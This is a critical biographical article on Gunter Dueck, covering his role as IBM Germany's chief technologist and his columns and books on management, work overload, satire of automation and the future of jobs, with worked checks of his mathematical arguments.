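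Dueck said in the podcast that virtualization software had not existed three or four years earlier. In fact, IBM had offered the basic technique on its mainframes since the early 1970s, and VMware had sold it for ordinary servers since 2001. It is fairer to say that the tools for managing many virtual servers at once had improved a great deal by 2010.

He expected that companies would soon order their computing ready-made. In the German transcript, IBM's *Dynamische Infrastruktur Lösungen für eine intelligente Welt*, he compares it to a prefabricated house and predicts that small firms will buy a data centre the way they buy a PC. The English transcript calls such a product an "IT factory" where the German has "IT-fabric". The translator may have confused the English word "fabric", a term for closely connected servers and storage, with the German *Fabrik*, a factory. But Dueck also uses the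 factory image himself when he speaks of "IT-Fabrikanlagen", or IT factory plants.

Besides buying the equipment, a company would define what services its IT should deliver, measure how well it delivered them and improve the process until much of it could run automatically. This leads to cloud computing, in which users get programs, data and computing power as services over a network. Staub (2009) called it a step towards "the industrialization of IT" in *Service Management for Cloud Computing*, an IBM Germany presentation, and Dueck's German CV uses almost the same phrase. Dueck's prediction was half right. Manufacturers did sell data centres in a box, but many small firms rented computing from cloud providers instead.

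"Dynamic infrastructure" was also a sales label. The brochure with Dueck's signature offers maintenance contracts, leasing and support for SAP's business software under that heading. Neither the brochure nor the podcast includes sales figures for the German business, so it is hard to judge how well it did under him.

### Chief technology officer

Dueck was chief technology officer of IBM Germany until August 2011, but the start of the appointment is harder to date. The English CV dates it only as "for the most recent years". In the 2010 podcast, the interviewer introduces him as "Chief Technologist", apparently the same post, while Dueck describes his job at the time as business leader for dynamic infrastructure. He therefore had the title by 2010 and held both roles for a time.

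The interviewer called the chief technologist the "technology and content conscience" of the senior management team. The phrase suggests an adviser who tells executives where technology is heading and whether their plans make technical sense. The role did not include running the company, and the January 2010 brochure names Martin Jetter as chairman of IBM Germany's management board.

IBM also used the title for much narrower jobs. O'Connell, the data warehouse specialist, was chief technology officer for data warehousing within one division. Employee Benefit News' *Bill O’Connell* describes his job as technical strategy for that field. Like Dueck, he was a Distinguished Engineer. Dueck's post was more prominent because it covered a whole country, but he was still one of several chief technology officers at IBM.

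Dueck left IBM in August 2011. In the German CV on Omnisophie, he says he left because he had reached 60, and jokes that he went into *Unruhestand*, a play on the German word for retirement that replaces rest with unrest. Sixty was the compulsory retirement age for IBM executives when Watson retired in 1971, but it is not known whether any such rule still applied to Dueck forty years later. Profiles often credit him with 25 years at IBM, rounded up from 24.

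### Honours and errors

Dueck's CVs list him as a fellow of the IEEE and of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's association of computer scientists. He is also a corresponding member of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences. For many years he sat on the boards of the Gesellschaft für Informatik and of the German mathematicians' association. In 2011 the trade paper *Computerwoche* ranked him 57th among the 100 most influential people in German information technology and communications.

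The NEXT conference's speaker page wrongly says that Dueck became an IEEE Fellow in 2011 and still works as a mathematics professor. He was already a Fellow when Janßen wrote in early 2001, and he had given up the professorship by 1987.

Startupnight's *Prof. Dr. Gunter Dueck*, from a 2017 event, lists him as chief technologist at IBM, six years after he left. It also says he earned his doctorate in 1977 after ten years of research "together with his father Rudolf Ahlswede", which would mean he started at about 16. The German CV calls Ahlswede his *wissenschaftlicher Vater*, or scientific father, meaning his academic mentor, and the translation probably dropped the adjective. The ten years cover their whole collaboration, most of which came after the doctorate.

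## Columns, books and talks on management, work and AI

Dueck began writing for a wider public while he was still at IBM. From 1999 he had a column he called "beta-inside" every two months in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the members' magazine of the Gesellschaft für Informatik. Dueck (2014) explains in *Dueck's Jahrmarkt der Futuristik*, his third volume of collected columns, that alpha stands for glossy brochures and splendid appearances, and beta for how things really are. The column was still running in February 2017, when *Core Competence Shift Happens* (2017) came out. Judging by its title, *Beta ade* (2017), or "Farewell, beta", was the last instalment.

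Many of the columns draw on his job. In one he describes trying to set up an internal Wikipedia for IBM. Colleagues asked in alarm whether anyone would be able to write whatever they liked, and he said yes. He says that IBM later used "Bluepedia" worldwide and that it won a corporate innovation award. He also makes fun of himself. When American executives considered renaming "dynamic infrastructure" in March 2009, he worried that new definitions would upset his revenue figures, and he adds that this is very often an important reason for changing nothing.

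### People as an optimization problem

The column led to *Wild Duck* (2000). In *Von Beta zu wilden Enten* (2013), a reprinted column, Dueck told his readers that they were partly responsible for his writing a book. Janßen noted in his review that Dueck reversed the usual procedure by using images from heuristic optimization to explain human behaviour, rather than images from the world to explain mathematics. Dueck mainly criticized the habit of measuring employees and steering them by a mathematical objective, such as a single score to maximize. Janßen found the book passionate and exciting.

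A firm that approves only changes that improve the next quarter's figures is doing a local search, and it gets stuck for the same reason a search program does. The comparison is limited, because a search program has a fixed goal and scoring its solutions doesn't change them, while people disagree about the goal and change their behaviour once someone measures it.

A column from July 2008, "Mathe-Gier gepaart mit Tunnelblick" (roughly "maths greed with tunnel vision"), contains his best argument of this kind. An optimal plan has no reserves, because it uses up at least one resource completely; otherwise it could still be improved. Suppose a bank must hold 8 euros of its own capital for every 100 it lends, and it has 8 euros and lends 100. If borrowers fail to repay 2 euros, its capital falls to 6, which supports only 75 euros of loans. It still has 98 euros outstanding, so it has to call in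 23, which may cause further losses. Dueck described this mechanism correctly some two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, though he did not predict the date or the scale of the crisis.

### Right, true and natural people

Dueck set out his philosophy in the trilogy *Omnisophie* (2003), *Supramanie* and *Topothesie*. His website is named after the first volume, which divides people into three kinds by how they mostly think. "Right" people follow rules and plans, like an ordinary computer program. "True" people rely on intuition, which Dueck compares to a neural network that produces a judgement immediately but no list of reasons for it. "Natural" people react at once, with instinct and will. Dueck explains their reactions using the identification theory from his Bielefeld years, since a body on the alert only has to recognize whether one particular signal has arrived.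 In his view, schools and companies suit the first kind and wear down the other two.

The scheme draws on personality tests, above all the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. This questionnaire places people on four scales, such as introversion to extraversion, and assigns them one of 16 types based on which half of each scale they fall in.

Psychologists object mainly to that last step. Most people score near the middle, so a small change in their answers can change their type. Suppose the scores on each scale are bell-shaped and correlate at 0.85 between two sittings, which is good for a questionnaire. Then about 18% of people switch sides on any one scale. If the four scales are independent, 54% get a different type the second time. Dueck's three kinds need fewer dividing lines and should be a little more stable, but most people will still be mixtures. The scheme is more useful for describing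 quarrels between, say, controllers and inventors than as a theory of personality.

In a column on quotas for women, he also uses the tests to argue that women are on average more cooperative and men more competitive, and that male managers resist the "soft" view of business rather than the women themselves. Even if the averages are right, the sexes overlap widely, and he offers no evidence that the difference explains who gets promoted. According to tests of his own personality, he has a gift "to see the end from the beginning", which he calls dubious because the end he sees is usually bad.

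### Satire: work for anyone

*Lean Brain Management* (2006) is a satire, so its proposals are the opposite of what Dueck wants. Seitz (2013), in *Buchbesprechung Lean Brain Management*, a student's review in comic-strip form, lays out the scheme. Intelligent employees are expensive, and in an ordinary company they waste their intelligence on vague targets and on getting round instructions that do not fit the work. The remedy has four parts:

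1. A small, hand-picked group of brilliant and chaotic people "moronizes" each process, which means making it foolproof.
2. Cheap, interchangeable staff, the "morons", carry out the fixed steps and produce standardized fakes of the real product.
3. A customer with a special wish hears that the system does not provide for it. If enough is at stake, the clever group builds the wish into the system and the company charges extra for it.
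4. Customers enter their own data and do the rest of the work themselves.

In the end, all the intelligence is in the system, and the company no longer pays anyone for being intelligent. Dueck then applies the same recipe to other fields, where patients diagnose themselves, judges look up sentences in a table, and soldiers fight wars in a computer game.

The *Financial Times* and getAbstract, a company that summarizes books, named it business book of the year for 2006. Seitz quotes a later comment by Dueck that the world had put his satire into practice instead of taking it as a warning. The comment is only partly a joke, since call-centre scripts and online self-service do fit the description. But companies were already using both in 2006, so Dueck was exaggerating something he could see around him. He returned to the idea without the satire in *Heute schon einen Prozess optimiert?* (2020),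 which has a chapter on how human intelligence "crystallizes" in processes.

*Direktkarriere* (2009) is a satirical manual for getting promoted without doing any work. It recommends faking the neuroses that suit the desired management post, and builds on a real study in which senior managers scored higher on some disorders than patients in institutions. Dueck recalls that several of his bosses at IBM took the book at face value and told him so "very emphatically".

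### Forecast: the end of simple services

*Aufbrechen!* (2010), whose title means roughly "Set out!", makes the same diagnosis in earnest. It grew partly out of sketches of the future that Dueck and a small team wrote in 2008 for a foresight project of the federal research ministry. Dueck argues that the internet does to services what factories did to crafts. Once software handles the routine part of a service, customers do the simple remainder themselves without pay, so it stops being an occupation. They bank and shop online, and they look up medical and legal questions they would once have taken to an adviser. Because the people who did this work need something else to do, Dueck thinks Germany should build new industries, such as self-driving cars, 3D printing and synthetic biology, and educate far more people for work that "the computer can't do by itself".

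*Professionelle Intelligenz* (2011) argues that expert knowledge is no longer enough, since professionals also have to negotiate, teach, sell and lead, and that schools hardly teach these skills. In a speech to the education minister, Annette Schavan, Dueck had already called for an end to chalk in the classroom and for Germany to develop and export educational technology.

The part of Dueck's forecast about customers has held up well. Germany has roughly half as many bank branches as in 2010, and most people no longer miss them. But the loss of simple jobs did not leave a shortage of work. The number of people in work in Germany rose from about 41 million in 2010 to about 46 million in 2025. The writer Thomas Ramge likewise told bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, that digitalization and machine learning had not led to fewer jobs over 20 years. This weakens Dueck's alarm but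 does not refute him, because he wrote about which jobs would survive, not about the total. He was plainly wrong to count universities among the service industries whose end he foresaw, as Germany has more students now than it had then.

Dueck's advice to move into demanding work is the weakest part of his argument. He assumed that computers would take the routine work and leave the demanding work to people, but AI systems now also do a good deal of demanding work, especially programming. In bidt's *SZ interview with sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer* (2025), Pfeiffer expects humans to still be ahead of AI in 2035 and calls for a realistic view of the subject. This is one expert's opinion, and the labour-market figures so far cannot confirm or refute it because they mostly reflect the years before such systems were any good.

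Dueck's February 2017 column on AI, *Künstliche Partner, Eltern, Chefs und überhaupt*, is also satire. He suspects that it may not be so hard to program an imitation of a human being. An automatic passenger would flinch whenever the driver brakes and comment on every traffic light. An automatic parent would repeat the same rules about table manners a thousand times. An automatic boss would announce that the company will lead the world market from next year, a strategy that is "clearly understandable and therefore easy to implement". Dueck also includes a figure he has used for years, the *Flachbildschirmrückseitenberater*, an adviser who sits behind a flat screen and reads the computer's decisions to the customer without understanding them.

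Dueck's joke in the column is about people. He writes that marriages, meetings and politics already run on routines, and that we want them to. He does not predict what machines will be able to do, and the column came out nearly six years before ChatGPT, so it does not show what he thinks of generative AI.

### Stupid together

*Schwarmdumm* (2015) was Dueck's greatest success with the public. The title, "swarm-stupid", mocks consultants who praise the swarm intelligence of ants and birds. Dueck argues that in most organizations "the whole is stupider than the sum of the individuals' intelligence", which he blames largely on targets that nobody can meet.

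Dueck's account is roughly that management raises targets every year until nobody has time to spare. Small mistakes, which people used to fix quietly, now delay everyone who depends on the result. The delays lead to meetings, which take up the time people could have used to catch up. Because each mistake affects someone's bonus, the meetings turn to blame. Each department sees only its own part, like the blind men in the fable who touch different parts of an elephant. At IBM, Dueck used to show a picture of that elephant with labels such as "chip producer" and "consultancy".

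Under this pressure groups settle for poor solutions. Dueck adapts a curve by Olivia Mitchell, who writes about giving presentations. A first attempt is simple because it leaves nearly everything out. Better versions are more complicated, and a solution becomes simple again only after much more thought, when someone has understood the problem. One person can choose to do that work, but unprepared managers meeting for an hour will paste together old slides instead.

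Dueck explains well why "a bit more" of everything can wreck a system that works. An ape ten times as tall as normal would weigh a thousand times as much, and its legs would break. Managers who double turnover overlook this kind of strain. In another example, an efficiency expert orders an ant colony to bring in 10% more food every year. The ants already collect everything nearby, so they have to go further. If food lies evenly around the nest, the amount within reach grows with the square of the distance, and the work of carrying it home grows with the cube. So 10% more food takes 15% more carrying. After ten years the colony brings in 2.6 times as much food for 4.2 times the work, not counting the inspectors the expert has appointed.

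In 2006 Dueck explained the mathematics of overload in *Logik erster Ordnung*, a column for the German mathematicians' association that he signed "IBM Chief Technologist". Managers dislike seeing an idle cashier. But if customers arrive at random and take varying times to serve, a cashier who is busy for a share u of the time will have n people at the till with probability (1 − u)uⁿ, and u/(1 − u) people on average, including the one being served.

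| Share of time in use | Jobs in the system | Of these, waiting | Average time to finish a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| 85% | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 8.1 | 10 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 18 | 20 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 100 hours |

Going from 50% to 85% utilization requires some patience. Going from 95% to 99% makes the queue five times as long for only 4 points more work. Dueck observes that a boss who is idle 1% of the time has 99 cases on the desk and takes this as proof of being important. He advises sitting around for about 15% of the working day. One manager replied that he was convinced, but that nobody would dare to do it.

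The formula is correct for a single server under these assumptions, but Dueck is wrong to say that four fires are waiting when the fire brigade is busy half the time, since the formula gives one. He calls the 15% reserve a "natural constant", but the right reserve depends on how irregular the work is and how much harm a delay does. He also makes fun of cities that merge their emergency departments, though the managers are partly right. Two separate surgeons, each busy 90% of the time, have 18 patients between them on average, while two who share one queue have about 9.5. The gain disappears if the city then cuts staff until both are busy 95% of the time, as Dueck expects it to.

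In *Mu! Mu! Mu! Nochmals über den Unsinn von Zahlendiktatur und Seelenüberlastung* (2016), Dueck makes the same complaint about how Western firms copied Toyota. The carmaker wanted to avoid waste, unevenness and overload (*muda*, *mura* and *muri*). Managers elsewhere focused on waste and neglected the other two, because accounting software shows idle capacity in red but doesn't show exhaustion. Toyota had promised its Japanese staff jobs for life, so it had good reason not to burn them out. Dueck thinks employees can bear too much work quite well, but not the feeling that it is pointless.

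The evidence in *Schwarmdumm* is mostly Dueck's own experience and invented dialogue, including a funny scene in which twenty people meet to plan a Christmas party and fail. It shows that groups can do worse than their members, and the book's sales suggest that many readers recognized this pattern. It doesn't show how common the pattern is or whether targets are the main cause. Groups can also do better than their members, for instance when someone averages estimates that people made independently. This is compatible with Dueck's account, because people don't judge independently in a meeting where everyone is watching the boss.

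Critics complained that the book offered no solution. In the preface to the 2018 paperback, Dueck answers that people should simply not join in, and admits that this is about as helpful as telling a glutton to eat half. He also mocks head offices by citing a study of marked ants in which only 2.6% worked tirelessly and a quarter did nothing. The study would have worked better as an argument for slack, because the same research group later found that idle ants take over when busy ones disappear.

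### Freelance since 2011

In April 2011, while still at IBM, Dueck spoke at re:publica, Berlin's annual conference on internet and society, about the internet as society's "operating system". He returned in later years, including 2016, when he spoke about cargo cults in management. His second column, the Daily Dueck, appeared about twice a month between March 2016 (number 261) and February 2017 (number 285). Number 261, *Mehr Ruhe oder mehr Stress?*, is about experts who need quiet for complex work. *Die Welt fragt – Dueck antwortet* ("The world asks, Dueck answers"), his podcast with Robert Kindermann, came second in a vote for the best podcast of 2014.

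The newspaper *Die Zeit* called Dueck the "court jester of the digital elite", and the careers magazine *karriereführer* repeated the phrase when it interviewed him in 2013. Dueck has complained that readers used the label to dismiss warnings he meant seriously.

In 2012 the Pirate Party, which campaigned for a free internet and open government, asked Dueck about running for federal president against Joachim Gauck, but he did not become a candidate. In 2017 he sat in the Federal Convention, which elects the president, as the party's nominee. State parliaments choose half of the convention's members and often send people who are not politicians.

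The German CV on Omnisophie is the source for most of his prizes and rankings. *Schwarmdumm* spent several months on the business bestseller lists and reached sixth place. Three of his books were among the ten finalists for the German business book prize, *Abschied vom Homo Oeconomicus* in 2008, *Das Neue und seine Feinde* in 2013 and *Schwarmdumm* in 2015, but the CV mentions no win. *Abschied vom Homo Oeconomicus* argues that long booms and slumps each produce their own view of human nature, so that employees are seen as the soul of the company in a boom and as a regrettable cost in a slump. Dueck concluded that all existing economic theories were wrong because they ignored this, and conceded that his conclusion sounded a little arrogant. The claim is untrue, as John Maynard Keynes was writing about the "animal spirits" of investors in 1936. *Das Neue und seine Feinde*, on how organizations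 block new ideas, won the *Hamburger Abendblatt*'s award for career book of the year.

Dueck's later books are gloomier. *Flachsinn* (2017) is about an economy that depends on attention and sensation. *Keine Sinnfragen, bitte!* (2022) follows the decline of Germany's large companies through 31 "pointless" episodes. When the pandemic stopped his lectures, Dueck turned an old satire on homeopathy into a thriller about the end of the world, and published part of it separately under the name of one of its characters, Praani Sangh. In December 2024 he announced a revised edition of *Schwarmdumm* for the following year, but it is unclear whether it has appeared.
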